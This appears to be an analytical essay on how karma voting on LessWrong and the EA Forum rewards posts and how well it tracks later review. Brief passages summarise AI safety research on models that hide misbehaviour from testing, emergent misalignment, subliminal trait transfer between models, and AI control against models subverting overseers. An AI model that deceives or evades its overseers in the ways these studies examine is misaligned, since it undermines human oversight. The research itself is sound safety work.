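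Those are the gains if nobody else votes. Suppose instead that readers keep adding half a point an hour while the post is on the page, the rate at which it collected its first 5. The 11 extra hours then bring in 5 or 6 points, which keep the post up longer and so bring in more points. The process stops because, at 14 points, each further point adds only about an hour, during which readers add half a point. Each round of gains is therefore about half the size of the one before, and the gains shrink further as the score rises. The post leaves the page after about 30 hours with about 24 points, instead of after 10 hours with 5. Of the 19 extra points, 9 come from the strong voter and 10 from other readers, even though none of those readers copied anyone's vote.

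This calculation assumes a post is either on the page or off it, but posts slide down gradually and get fewer readers as they go. It also ignores the other posts on the page. On a busy day, the same post would need more points to last ten hours. An EA Forum user once complained that a week of posts for a themed debate had wiped out their piece on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

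Recommendations take up half of the list in LessWrong's Enriched tab, according to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. This leaves fewer places for new posts, so a new post may need more early points to hold one. By default, the site also gives extra weight to posts tagged as rationality or world modelling, a change the team made when posts about AI seemed likely to take over the page. An alignment post without either tag may need a few more points to rank equally with a post that has one.

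### Voting towards a total

Some forum users vote in a way that would counteract snowballing. In a 2020 LessWrong question, *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be?*, Rafael Harth reported strong-downvoting a post that he would have upvoted if its score had been lower. He thought the post was good, but not as good as its score suggested. He also asked other users how they voted, and most said they gave some weight to the existing total without making it their main concern. A LessWrong developer had earlier guessed, from interviews with users, that 30% to 60% of them thought of karma as having a correct level.

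If every reader upvotes whatever they mildly like, a post's total mostly measures how many people saw it, and a mildly pleasant post seen by everyone beats an excellent one seen by few. Voters who aim at a total can prevent this by withholding upvotes once a post has enough. The user jimmy, replying to Harth, pointed out that if everyone pushes the score towards the number they consider right, it settles at the median of those numbers.

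Another respondent thought the median was the problem. If 45% of readers love a post and 55% are indifferent to it, the majority will vote it down to a middling score, whereas under ordinary voting they would leave it alone and it would do well. This may often happen to specialised research, since most LessWrong readers can't tell whether a technical result is important. In practice people may be more cautious. Harth himself said he usually didn't vote on posts he got nothing out of, because other readers might be getting more.

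Others objected that the result depends on who votes first. A commenter on *Karma votes blind to or accounting for score* gave the example of a post that five people would upvote whatever its score, while five others like it but think it deserves no more than 5 points. The post ends at 5 if the first group votes first, because the second group then abstains, and at 10 if the second group votes first. In a more extreme case, if 20 people want to downvote a post, 20 think it should be at exactly zero, and 5 like it, its final score could be anywhere from −20 to +5. So voting towards a total can reduce snowballing but still leave the score depending a good deal on luck.

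To add this damping to the worked example, suppose half the readers who would have upvoted the post at 5 points decide that 14 is already enough, so that it now gains a quarter of a point an hour. It then leaves the page after about 24 hours with about 18 points, and other readers add 4 points to the strong vote instead of 10. The strong vote still more than doubles the post's time on the page, because voters who abstain don't push it back down. Only downvotes would do that, and several people in these discussions said they very rarely downvote something because its score is too high.

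A high starting score might even reduce the number of votes an author gets from others. When LessWrong introduced strong votes, the software strong-upvoted each new post and comment on its author's behalf, so the work of established users started several points ahead. One such user objected that readers would be less likely to upvote a comment already at 9, so authors with a lot of karma would get less encouragement from other people. The developers hadn't considered this and weren't sure how to test it.

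The amount of damping depends on whether people vote as they say they do. Glenski and Weninger mention a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on their voting, which doesn't fit well with the experiments. But one EA Forum user noticed that they tended to vote in whichever direction a post was already going, and another suspected that they held back from upvoting low-scoring posts for fear of promoting something with a flaw they had missed. A respondent to Harth who usually didn't vote said that, if they did, they would treat the current score as evidence of a post's value to the community, which is sensible for one reader but leads to herding when many do it.

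A post's current score probably matters as well. One respondent voted only on their reaction to a post when it had between 1 and about 25 points, and considered the total only outside that range. If this is common, the damping mostly affects posts that are already doing well and does little at low scores, where a single strong vote affects the ranking most.

### Has anyone tested the forums?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns votes on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. Users of LessWrong and the EA Forum have proposed such experiments, in which a bot would upvote or downvote new posts and someone would check the scores some days later, but neither proposal seems to have led to a result. Neither field experiment seems to have been directly replicated in 2020 or later, so the best evidence about votes comes from two other sites as they were more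 than ten years ago.

The nearest thing to a test of this is a small experiment by gwern (2013), a pseudonymous writer and longtime LessWrong user, in *LW anchoring experiment*. In February 2012 another user had noticed that many of LessWrong's highest-scoring articles had a first comment beginning with "upvoted". To find out whether such comments caused the high scores, gwern registered a second account and flipped a coin after publishing each article. On heads, the account commented "Upvoted" with a stock reason, such as "very interesting". On tails, it commented "Downvoted" with a reason such as "not enough math". A few other authors joined in with their own posts. The account never voted on the articles, although the more recent post *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* describes the experiment as using random upvotes and downvotes, which would have been a better test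 of karma.

After a month, the 8 posts with a positive comment averaged 44 points and the 9 with a negative one averaged 21. Much of the gap came from one article by Scott Alexander, the most popular writer in the sample, which got 120. Without it, the positive group averaged 33. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The p-value was 0.11 for all 17 posts and 0.20 without Alexander's article, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the remaining one about one time in five. gwern still took the data as some evidence of an effect, since a sample this small would reach significance only if the effect were enormous, but didn't think ten points of karma would have important consequences.

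In the replies to gwern's post, Vladimir Nesov said that the one-line explanations had struck him more as "insane" than as positive or negative, which could have hidden any effect. After a while, at least one participating author also forgot to post the comments. The experiment suggests an early comment might matter on LessWrong, but it provides no evidence about early votes.

People who run and use the forums worry about the visibility effect. When a user complained that a few quick downvotes could remove a post from the EA Forum's frontpage, a member of the Forum's team agreed that this was a bad problem and said it made it fairly random which posts got past about 10 points. A commenter on *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* was more concerned about posts than replies, because an early downvote can badly hurt a post's visibility. The EA Forum team's view deserves some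 weight because staff can see the traffic and vote records, but they have not published figures to support it. Comparing karma with LessWrong's later reviews of the same posts, as people have done for posts from 2018, can't settle the question either, because it doesn't show how a post would have done with different early votes.

A proper test could be much smaller than the one on Reddit. Without the 120-point article, the scores in gwern's sample had a standard deviation of about 16 points within each group. With that much spread, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level would need about 80 posts to detect a ten-point difference and about 900 to detect a three-point difference, which is roughly the effect of one upvote on Reddit. Karma has a longer tail than this calculation assumes, so the true numbers would be higher, but a busy forum should still have enough posts,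 particularly if the random vote were a strong one.

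## Does voting favour accessible writing over careful results?

Even without luck and herding, a post's karma would still depend on how many people can follow it well enough to have an opinion of it. Almost anyone who opens LessWrong can read a clear essay on why AI might be dangerous, but a careful result about one training method may interest only a few hundred readers, however good it is.

### What audience size does to a score

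Leaving out downvotes, a post's karma is roughly:

karma ≈ N × v × s

Here N is the number of people who read the post, v is the share of them who vote, and s is the average strength of their votes.

Suppose 3,000 people read an accessible essay, 5% of them vote, and their votes average 2 points. The essay gets 300 karma from 150 voters. A technical post reaches only 200 specialists, but they like it more, so 20% of them vote and their votes average 3 points. The post gets 120 karma from 40 voters. The essay gets two and a half times as much karma, although the specialists were four times as likely to vote and voted more strongly.

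The 40 specialists would have to give an average of 7.5 points each to draw level. A strong vote is worth 7 or 8 points only when the voter has between 2,500 and 10,000 karma, so nearly all 40 would have to be established users casting strong votes. Otherwise, half of the 200 would have to vote instead of a fifth.

Karma also can't measure how much each reader gained. If the essay is worth ten minutes of work to each reader and the technical post is worth five hours, the essay's total value is 500 hours and the technical post's is 1,000, so the technical post is twice as useful with 40% of the karma. A member of the EA Forum's team made much the same argument in an unfinished draft. Narrow posts tend to be more useful per reader because the writer knows exactly who the readers are and can give them what they lack, but even the most grateful reader can give only one strong vote. The team member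 was content with this as long as everyone who needed a specialised post saw it, but in practice such posts left the frontpage too fast.

That problem makes the formula too favourable to the technical post, because N itself depends on karma. A post that only 200 people would value may drop out of sight before most of them have visited the site.

The technical post earned more points per reader than the essay, 0.6 compared with 0.1. One EA Forum user suggested looking at the ratio of karma to views, because a high ratio might reveal a good post with a boring title. The ratio is also biased, since a post that only the author's friends open would score very well. People outside the sites' teams can't easily calculate it.

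Downvotes also distort the total. Another user pointed out that a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes of equal strength gets the same total as a post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. The first post had a mixed reception, and the second probably pleased nearly everyone in a small audience.

### Community posts on the EA Forum

The EA Forum's team found the audience effect in its own data. The ten highest-karma posts of 2022 were all community posts, meaning posts about the effective altruism movement itself, although such posts received less than a third of all karma that year. If each place in the top ten had a one-third probability of going to a community post, all ten would go to community posts about one time in 59,000.

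Two members of the team explained this with a Venn diagram whose circles stand for people interested in global health, forecasting, animal welfare and so on. These groups share few interests, but nearly all of them care about the movement, so "community" sits where the circles overlap. A post about the movement therefore gets votes from every group, whereas a post about malaria gets them from only one. Most votes are upvotes, so more voters usually means more karma.

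A second diagram illustrates the same point about difficulty. Some posts need no knowledge of history, some no technical background and some no economics, and anyone can weigh in on posts that need none of these. The team compared the result to bike-shedding, the tendency of committees to spend longer on the colour of a bicycle shed than on a complicated decision, because everyone has a view about the shed.

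The Forum team worried that readers who judge the Forum by its top posts, as is natural, get a skewed picture of it. They also worried about the effect on authors. In their hypothetical example, someone writes about a problem with randomised trials that matters to their work, and gets a little appreciation and perhaps some questions. The same person then dashes off a post about the Forum's font and gets a great deal of karma. After a few such experiences, the author may come to believe that the community values the second kind of writing more, and drift towards it. The team gave no figures on how often this happens.

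The analysis drew several objections. One commenter thought the problem was mass communication in general, and asked what entitled the team to decide which posts were more important. Another noted that the post named no specific overrated or undervalued posts. The same commenter pointed out that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranked building effective altruism among the world's most pressing problems, so the votes might be right.

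A team member replied that the argument didn't depend on community topics being unimportant. Among posts about the Forum itself, a discussion of fonts is likely to get more attention than one about improving fact-checking, even if nearly everyone agrees that fact-checking matters more. This is a good answer because it compares two subjects that interest the same people. The audience effect should therefore also appear within alignment, where readers may all care about the same problem but differ in how much of the mathematics they can follow.

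Timing is a better reason to be cautious about the ten-out-of-ten figure. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. Posts about the aftermath would have drawn huge audiences under almost any voting system, so another year might have looked less extreme. The team was still at least 90% confident that it would do something about the problem, and community posts later got their own section of the frontpage.

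One commenter saw an advantage in the imbalance. Most work on global development happens outside effective altruism, so a paper on it might get better feedback from development economists than from Forum users, many of whom are students or work on something else. The commenter thought this applied less to AI safety, because so many people working on it belong to the movement. Alignment researchers whose posts get little attention therefore have fewer other places to seek feedback.

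### Stating a problem and trying to solve it

In the LessWrong thread *A tricky thing about feedback on LW*, the user lemonhope made a stronger complaint, imagining a community looking for a target. A post suggesting that there may be a target somewhere gets 50 points, an essay on what "target" really means gets 100, and a fictional allegory about targets and arrows gets 500. Someone who shoots an arrow and misses gets 5 points and a comment saying they missed. Someone who hits the target and brings back its head gets 40. The numbers are invented, and lemonhope admitted there were counterexamples, but several experienced users broadly agreed.

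Lemonhope's explanation was that people who do something concrete can fail in ways others can point out, while people who discuss the problem in general terms are hard to catch in an error. Readers of the thread offered audience size as another explanation, and one gave a pair of real posts as an example.

In April 2026, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" was first in LessWrong's all-time ranking. The post sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting that advanced AI will kill everyone, and people who don't work on alignment can understand it. LessWrong lists it at 956 points and 711 comments.

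The second, *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022), appeared 24 days later, on 29 June. It proposed a way to train AI models to behave well in unfamiliar situations. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, then trains the model not to. But a deceptive model might misbehave only in circumstances that nobody thinks to test. Jermyn's method adds a second program, the Surgeon, which changes the model's internal activity directly until the output goes wrong. Training then adjusts the model to behave well despite the interference. The Surgeon only has to find internal activity that produces the bad behaviour, not the input that would trigger it. Jermyn also explained that the Surgeon needs limits, because if it could alter the last layers freely, it could force any output and the model would learn nothing useful.

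Jermyn's post has 52 points and 13 comments according to LessWrong's *Adversarial Training* page, and 24 points on the Alignment Forum. The reader who compared the two had once considered it the most undervalued post on the site, relative to its promise. Later work partly supports that opinion. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, a 2025 journal paper, found that latent adversarial training could make models more robust to failures without examples that trigger them. It credits the post among several earlier discussions, two of them from 2019. Open Philanthropy also linked to the post in a list of technical safety research it wanted to fund.

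The comparison is still a weak test of the theory about audiences. Yudkowsky was the site's founder and best-known writer, so his list would have drawn many readers whatever its content. It is the most popular post in the site's history, and 52 points was a good score at the time. Of the 50 posts in LessWrong's listing for 3 to 6 June 2022, half scored 12 or less, and only ten scored more than 52. Two other posts by Jermyn in that listing, "Give the AI safe tools" and "Give the model a model-builder", got 3 points each, so voters apparently did notice that latent adversarial training was the better idea.

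The same listing supports another reply to lemonhope, that the complaint suffers from survivorship bias. Many posts that describe a problem in general terms get almost no votes and are forgotten. In those four days, "Why do some people try to make AGI?" got 14 points and "Some questions I've been pondering..." got 1. The commenter who made this point thought that a decent attempt at a problem tended to reach about 50 points even if nobody commented. If that is right, scores vary much more for general posts than for concrete attempts, so general posts fill the top of the list even though a typical one may do no better than a typical attempt. A researcher hoping for a hit would then have reason to prefer general posts, but one trying to maximise their average score would have little reason to do so.

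Comments seem to be an even worse guide than karma for mathematical work. One reader enjoyed and upvoted posts on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world, but didn't comment because they didn't feel competent to add anything. The silence made it harder for the next reader to speak up. Such posts may therefore have more appreciative readers than their authors can see, although the authors can't learn from upvotes which step of a proof was unclear.

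Other participants thought that framing deserved its rewards. One suggested that independent thinkers prefer it because it has higher status than filling in the details. Another replied that they might find the existing frames inadequate, especially in alignment, where researchers often say the field has no agreed way to describe its central problem. If so, a good new description could be worth more than another result obtained under a poor one. A third observed that success may bring rewards outside the forum. An impressive piece of code can lead to a job, so its author may not much mind getting only 40 points.

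A more recent thread, *Dom Polsinelli's shortform*, returned to the question for alignment in particular. Polsinelli asked whether anyone felt they had made a substantial technical contribution to AI safety, because top posts seemed to state the problem more often than they offered partial solutions. One respondent pointed to inoculation prompting, which instructs models to misbehave during training so that they are less likely to do so afterwards. Another listed possible reasons for the pattern: readers might ignore incremental progress, alignment might be hard, or the progress might be happening inside AI companies. Only the first is a fault in the voting, because even perfect voters would put statements of the problem at the top if few good solutions existed or few reached the forum.

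### Alignment posts in 2025 and 2026

The evidence from recent scores is mixed. In LessWrong's ranking of posts from 2025, a short story came first with 785 points, and a post needed 304 to make the top 50. Three of the 50 announced research findings from teams of scientists or AI companies, and a few more described informal experiments. The table compares some of the popular posts from that list and from LessWrong's ranking for the first months of 2026 with technical posts that got less notice.

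| Post | Published | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 3 April 2025 | 676 | 222 |
| How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret | 6 January 2026 | 379 | 32 |
| A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models | 19 June 2025 | 372 | 40 |
| Subliminal Learning | 22 July 2025 | 343 | 40 |
| Emergent Misalignment | 25 February 2025 | 334 | 92 |
| Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case | 4 February 2026 | 288 | 28 |
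| AlgZoo | 26 January 2026 | 181 | 7 |
| Attribution-based parameter decomposition | 25 January 2025 | 107 | 21 |
| Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability | 29 January 2025 | 68 | 0 |
| Gaming TruthfulQA | 16 January 2025 | 64 | 3 |

"Subliminal Learning" and "Emergent Misalignment" are the best evidence against the idea that voters ignore careful results. The first reported that language models can pass behavioural traits to each other through hidden signals in data. The second reported that training a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. Both are experimental papers, and they outscored nearly every essay published that year. Their findings are also surprising and easy to state in a sentence, which gives them a large audience in the formula's sense. One reply to lemonhope said that concrete empirical safety research is often well received.

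The work in the lower rows takes more effort to read. AlgZoo, from the Alignment Research Center, is a collection of tiny models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet fully explained, a challenge that mainly interests people who try to explain models. On LessWrong it scored slightly higher than that month's announcement of a new constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, but it got 7 comments and the announcement got 47. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a trained network into simpler parts, reached 107 points in LessWrong's listing for early 2025, a respectable score but about a third of what "Emergent Misalignment" got a month later.

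Readers do reward careful criticism when they already know its target. AI 2027 was a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, and a 39-minute critique of its forecasting models got more than half as many points as the scenario. The critique of the "Hot Mess" paper from Anthropic, a company almost all readers have heard of, also did well. Few readers use TruthfulQA, a dataset for testing whether models repeat common falsehoods. "Gaming TruthfulQA" showed that simple rules of thumb could exploit weaknesses in the dataset, which anyone relying on it needed to know, but it got only 64 points in LessWrong's listing.

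Format may explain part of that gap. "Gaming TruthfulQA" and "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" were one-minute posts linking to longer work elsewhere. People who followed the links may have read the full work and never come back to vote.

Comparing posts by the same author removes the effect of the author's name. LessWrong (2025) lists two that the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes published within a week in December 2025. One, on why arguments that alignment is hard seem alien to human intuition, got 357 points. The other, calling for a new field to study the design of reward functions (the rules that score a system during training), got 118. Neither reports an experiment, so the difference probably comes more from the subject than from the care Byrnes took.

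Another LessWrong author compared the karma of their slow and quick posts. Two posts on social status, which together took a month of full-time work, got 71 and 36 points, an average of about 54. Three posts that took a few hours each got 57, 60 and 121, an average of about 79. The author thought long projects gather technical detail that makes them less fun to read, while quick posts are full of stories and speculation. Their recipe for high karma was a catchy title, a current controversy and beliefs the audience already holds. They didn't recommend following it, and were especially proud of several of their lowest-scoring posts.

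Eukaryote's *writing advice why people like your quick bullshit takes*, from November 2025, describes a month-long event where each resident published something every day. Some were disappointed that their researched pieces went unread while posts they had rushed out before midnight spread widely. Eukaryote argues that a quick post is short and needs little background because its author knows little more than the reader does, while an expert has trouble remembering what other people don't know.

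The replies were less uniform. One author said that their most researched posts were also their most popular. Another reported that some high-effort posts had ended at 2, 44 and 57 points, while others had reached 241, 295 and 336. The three successful ones had all been written specifically for LessWrong's readers. That suggests an author can raise N by working harder on the explanation, without doing less careful research, though there must be a limit for a proof that needs a graduate course to follow.

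A post can reach the right people even when its audience is small. Eukaryote once summarised an 83-page report on biosecurity. Few people noticed the summary, but one of them was a major funder in the field, who later came up to eukaryote at an event to say how useful it had been.

### What a high or low score tells a reader

One EA Forum user defended karma as it is. They took a high score to mean that a post was probably interesting and accessible to a general reader, which was what they wanted to know before opening it. They argued that the score would be less useful to most people if long technical treatises filled the top places, however good they were. They added that most readers aren't qualified to judge a specialised post, so it would be unreasonable to expect their votes to measure its quality.

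A member of the Forum's team agreed that karma needn't measure quality. They saw its main purpose as ordering the frontpage so that people saw what would be most useful to them. This is a reasonable defence of using karma to choose what to read, but it doesn't help a grantmaker who is comparing two researchers and wants to know whether their results are right and whether anyone needed them.

The same user thought that karma has few false positives (bad posts with high scores) and many false negatives (good posts with low scores). Suppose a forum has 200 posts, half of them good, and only 40 have wide appeal, again half of them good. If a high score takes both quality and wide appeal, 20 posts score high and all are good. Of the other 180, 80 are good, or 44%. A high score would therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a post is good from 50% to 100%, while a low score would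 lower it only to 44%.

The weak point is the assumption that readers can tell a good post from a bad one when both appeal to them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in *rohinmshah's shortform* that he saw a fairly highly upvoted post with basically wrong reasoning perhaps once or twice a month. He meant errors that the author could have avoided with what they already knew, and he listed examples from both the EA Forum and LessWrong. If half of the 20 bad posts with wide appeal in the example above also scored highly, a third of the high-scoring posts would be bad.

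Shah's estimate doesn't give a rate, because he didn't say how many highly upvoted posts he had read. There are other signs that he is right about the risk. The literature reviewer's two retracted posts had scored higher than the careful ones. Harth, in *Rafael Harth's shortform*, complained that it was getting easier to collect karma on LessWrong with posts of little substance that state what most people already believe. Another user called these "nod posts" and thought they had some value as reminders but earned too much karma. When someone asked how Harth knew this was getting easier, nobody in the thread gave figures.

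Readers may miss errors in posts they agree with, since people check an argument less closely when they like its conclusion. Shah thought most voters hadn't noticed the mistakes. At least sometimes, a post's karma began to fall after he posted a comment explaining what was wrong, though he hadn't tracked this carefully. He also said he didn't write such comments on every flawed post he saw, because each took a fair amount of work.

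## Does karma agree with what readers value a year later?

Most votes probably arrive in a post's first days, before anyone has built on the idea or had much time to find its mistakes. LessWrong users judge each year's posts again in an Annual Review, which starts after the year is over and the excitement has died down. Several people have compared the two judgements and found moderate agreement. Posts with more karma tend to do better in the Review, but when two nominated posts are compared, the one with more karma does worse more than a third of the time.

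### How the Annual Review works

The LessWrong team launched the first Review in November 2019, for posts from 2018. LessWrong describes it as something like the site's peer review process, held late enough for flaws to have surfaced. *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), a team member's announcement of the round for 2024 posts, argues for the Review on the grounds that few of the questions LessWrong's users discuss have answers that anyone can check with a quick experiment. Machine-learning experiments are often easy to repeat, but it's unclear how much they reveal about whether and how AI will kill everyone, the question behind much of the research. Without some later check, users could go on repeating attractive ideas that were wrong.

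Raymond Arnold, who has run several rounds of the Review, gave other purposes for it in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (2024). It gives newcomers a list of the best posts and rewards authors for writing things of lasting importance. Arnold most hoped that, as a side effect, two months of voting and arguing would get members to work out collectively how the year's ideas fit together.

The process starts with two weeks of preliminary voting by users whose accounts are old enough, and a post needs two positive votes to go forward. For the next four weeks, people write reviews, which are special comments on what a post added, whether its claims are accurate and how it changed what the reviewer did. Any post with at least one review then enters a two-week final vote.

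Final votes can be positive or negative. The guidance suggests 1 for a good post, 4 for a quite important one and 9 for "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". Each voter has 500 points to spend, and a vote of strength n costs:

cost = n(n + 1) / 2

A vote of 1 therefore uses 1 point, a 4 uses 10 and a 9 uses 45. The whole budget covers eleven 9s or fifty 4s, so voters have a reason to save the highest votes for the posts they care about most. If someone goes over budget, the software scales all their votes down.

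The site lists the top 50 posts on a page called Best of LessWrong and promotes them at the top of its home page. The team also published the winners from the first three rounds as printed books. In the 2022 round, 31 of the 227 reviews won prizes of $50 to $200, for a total of $2,900. Reviews also appear beside the winning post wherever the site promotes it, but only if they have at least 10 karma. This gives critics a reason to write. "AI Control", a paper on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their overseers, came first among posts from 2023, and John Wentworth's argument against that line of research appears alongside it.

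The latest completed round covered posts from 2024 and ended in February 2026. Users nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts, and 196 of those got at least one review and finished with a positive total. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI and philosophy, took first place and had six posts in the top 50. Only 94 people wrote reviews, and 135 of the 363 voters cast the six or more votes that the team asked for.

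| Posts from | Published | Nominated | Share nominated | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,703 | 75 | 4% | 59 |
| 2021 | 4,506 | 452 | 10% | 238 |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 11% | 333 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 11% | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 14% | 363 |

### How closely the results follow karma

The best numbers come from the 2018 round, because the team published a spreadsheet with both karma and Review totals. A user calculated that the correlation between them was 0.355, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.425 without "Affordance Widths", a post that did very badly in the Review because voters objected to its author.

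Squaring the correlation shows that karma accounted for 13% of the variation in Review totals, or 18% without the outlier. If both scores followed bell curves, the post with more karma would also have the higher Review total in about 62% to 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With only about 74 posts, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.355 runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.54.

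In scatterplots of the data, the relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and then faded. One user took this as weak evidence of herding, or of popular posts gaining points through visibility. A developer instead pointed out that until June 2018 every vote on LessWrong counted at the voter's full strength, which could have inflated the scores of very popular posts from the first half of that year. Another user thought the relationship held throughout except for three posts at the top, which are too few to settle the matter.

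For 2019, 88 voters judged 116 posts. Oliver Habryka wrote in the team's *2019 Review* results (2021) that votes and karma had "little correlation" in both rounds. He gave no figure, and a correlation of 0.355 is more than most people would mean by "little". Habryka saw the low correlation as a sanity check, since a Review that reproduced the karma ranking would not be worth the effort. That is true, but a random ranking would also pass this check, so his trust in the Review has to rest on other grounds, such as hindsight and the written arguments.

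The team has published results for every round since, but nobody seems to have calculated their correlation with karma, though the 2022 and 2023 rankings are complete enough for someone to do it in an afternoon. "AGI Ruin", the highest-scoring post in LessWrong's history, also came first in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024). Jermyn's "Latent Adversarial Training", which got 52 points, isn't among the 161 posts with a positive total. For these two posts, the Review's results were consistent with karma. Later researchers did develop Jermyn's idea, so its low ranking is slight evidence against the hope that the Review will rescue neglected technical work.

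Two of the best-known interpretability papers of those years also missed the top 50. "Toy Models of Superposition" came 73rd among posts from 2022, and "Towards Monosemanticity" came 74th in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025). LessWrong voters may have been right to prefer other posts for their own purposes, but few interpretability researchers would rank the two papers so low. The surprisingly successful experiments of 2025, such as "Subliminal Learning", don't yet have review results to compare with their karma, but on the usual schedule they should in the winter of 2026–27.

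### What pushes the correlation down, and what pushes it up

The 2018 comparison covers only nominated posts. The other 1,600 or so from that year mostly had less karma and would presumably have got few Review votes, so including them would have made the relationship look stronger. Statisticians call this range restriction. It is the same difficulty that MATS faced when it compared coding scores with mentors' ratings of the fellows it had already admitted. Suppose r is the correlation among all posts and u is the spread of karma among nominated posts, as a fraction of the spread among all posts. Then, if selection depends on karma, the correlation among nominated posts is:

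r(nominated) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If r is 0.7 and u is 0.5, the formula gives 0.44. So karma could predict later opinion quite well across the whole site and still produce a figure like the one for 2018. Nobody has published u, and for raw karma it may be 1 or more, because a few nominated posts have very high scores that widen the spread. The formula works better for ranks or for the logarithm of karma.

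Chance also lowers the correlation. Fifty-nine people voted in the 2018 round, and a different 59 would have produced somewhat different totals. If 70% of the variation in each score were stable and the rest were luck, the expected correlation would be at most 0.7, even if karma and the Review measured exactly the same thing.

Other features of the Review increase the correlation. People vote on posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read a post that spent days on the frontpage, so a large audience raises a post's Review total as well as its karma. The nominations page probably strengthens this effect by showing each voter a list of posts they have already voted on, commented on or read. In the first round, the team hid authors' names and randomized the order of posts, which would have reduced some other biases. It has since prioritized helping people get through the list.

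Karma also determines how much a Review vote counts. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the 2018 round, and later the team gave such users triple weight. In the 2022 round they made up 121 of the 333 voters and cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes. If everyone's votes were about the same size, the tripling gave them roughly 79% of the total weight. Since the 2023 round, the software has multiplied each person's votes by their strong-vote strength, which Arnold put at 8 or 9 for most long-term users and as much as 14 for a few. The people with the most influence over karma therefore also have the most influence over the Review, and some of the agreement between the two comes from the same people voting in both. In the 2020 round, though, established users had a different favourite from voters as a whole.

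It isn't clear whether these effects leave the published figures too high or too low. The range problem may be larger for 2018, when users nominated only 4% of posts. In a recent round, users nominated 14% and the voting was weighted more steeply, so the net effect could be different.

The Review is also better at confirming good posts than at exposing bad ones. One commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* proposed an "anti-review" of popular posts that turned out to be false or badly confused. Someone replied that a list of high-karma posts that did poorly in the Review would serve the same purpose. But that list could also include fundraising appeals, obituaries and April Fools' jokes, which may get hundreds of points without anybody thinking they belong among the year's best ideas. Another commenter noted that critics of an unreviewed post have a reason not to review it, because a single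 review, even a hostile one, sends the post to the final vote.

### Two comparisons from the EA Forum

The EA Forum held its own review in the winter of 2021–22, covering everything published before 2021. The rules, in *Effective Altruism: The First Decade (Forum Review)* (2021), were similar to LessWrong's, except that one positive vote was enough for a nomination. *Karma Police* (2022), by Forum user Nathan Young, compared the results with karma. Young looked for each of the review's top 150 posts in the Forum's list of the 371 posts with the most karma, which the Forum had adjusted for the smaller readership of earlier years. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, which Young called a passing grade.

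However, more than half of the 150 posts weren't in the karma list, and Young gave each of these the same made-up karma rank of 1,000. The 0.47 therefore depends heavily on whether a post made the top 371 and less on where it ranked there, and a made-up rank of 500 or 2,000 would have given a different number. Because Young started from the Review's favourites, the comparison includes valued posts that karma missed but not popular posts that voters later thought little of. The more informative result is that anyone who had read only the 371 highest-karma posts would have missed most of what Review voters chose as the best of the decade.

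Accessible writing kept its advantage in hindsight, though. *Results from the First Decade Review* (Lizka, 2022) lists 14 prize-winning posts, none of which reported technical AI research. Many were short essays on general themes, such as why people struggle to care in proportion to large numbers. One was an anonymous account of a year spent failing to get a job in effective altruism, and posts like this about the movement also do well in ordinary voting. However, the first prize went to a demanding piece on economic growth.

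The other comparison replaced voters with one person's estimates of impact. In *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, Sempere (2021) tried to estimate how much good each of ten prize-winning posts had done, measured in "quality-adjusted research papers" (QARPs). On this scale, a good blog post is worth about a thousandth of a QARP, an excellent one a hundredth, a fairly valuable paper a tenth and a particularly valuable paper one. Sempere guessed that a 2018 review of AI alignment charities had influenced between $100,000 and $1 million of donations, gave its author a third of the credit, and arrived at 0.04 to 0.8 QARPs. A post arguing that effective altruists had overrated the climate charity Cool Earth got between −0.005 and 0.02.

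Another Forum user took the midpoint of each range and fitted it to karma. The correlation was about 0.4 with karma itself, its logarithm, its square root or its square. This is much weaker evidence than Young's similar correlation of 0.47. It used only eight posts, presumably because Sempere had valued the other two in dollars. The p-value was 0.3, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with nearly any relationship. The fitted line also implausibly put fewer than four points of karma between a good post and an excellent one, which is worth ten times as much on Sempere's scale.

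The estimates weren't fully independent of karma either. For a post about one organisation's hiring round, Sempere took its many upvotes as a sign that people had found it valuable. Sempere also warned readers not to take the figures too seriously and said some of the inputs came out of thin air. All ten posts had won a prize, so the comparison can't show whether karma separates good posts from poor ones.

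### Counting links

Academics often judge a paper by its citations, and a forum can count links in the same way. In the LessWrong thread *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023), one commenter argued that LessWrong should rank research by the links it has recently received from other posts. They reasoned that people usually upvote within days, often before reading much beyond the title, whereas authors link to a post when they have found a use for it. Links also build up over months, so a slow-starting post has time to catch up. Arnold published a list of posts by link count later that year, but nobody seems to have systematically compared such counts with karma or the Review results.

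Links have some of the same problems as votes. Writers can only link to posts they know about, which favours posts that were prominent from the start, and older posts have had longer to collect links. Critics also link to the posts they are attacking. Some links mean very little, such as the one to the 2019 Review results page from a question about what LessWrong's logo is supposed to represent.

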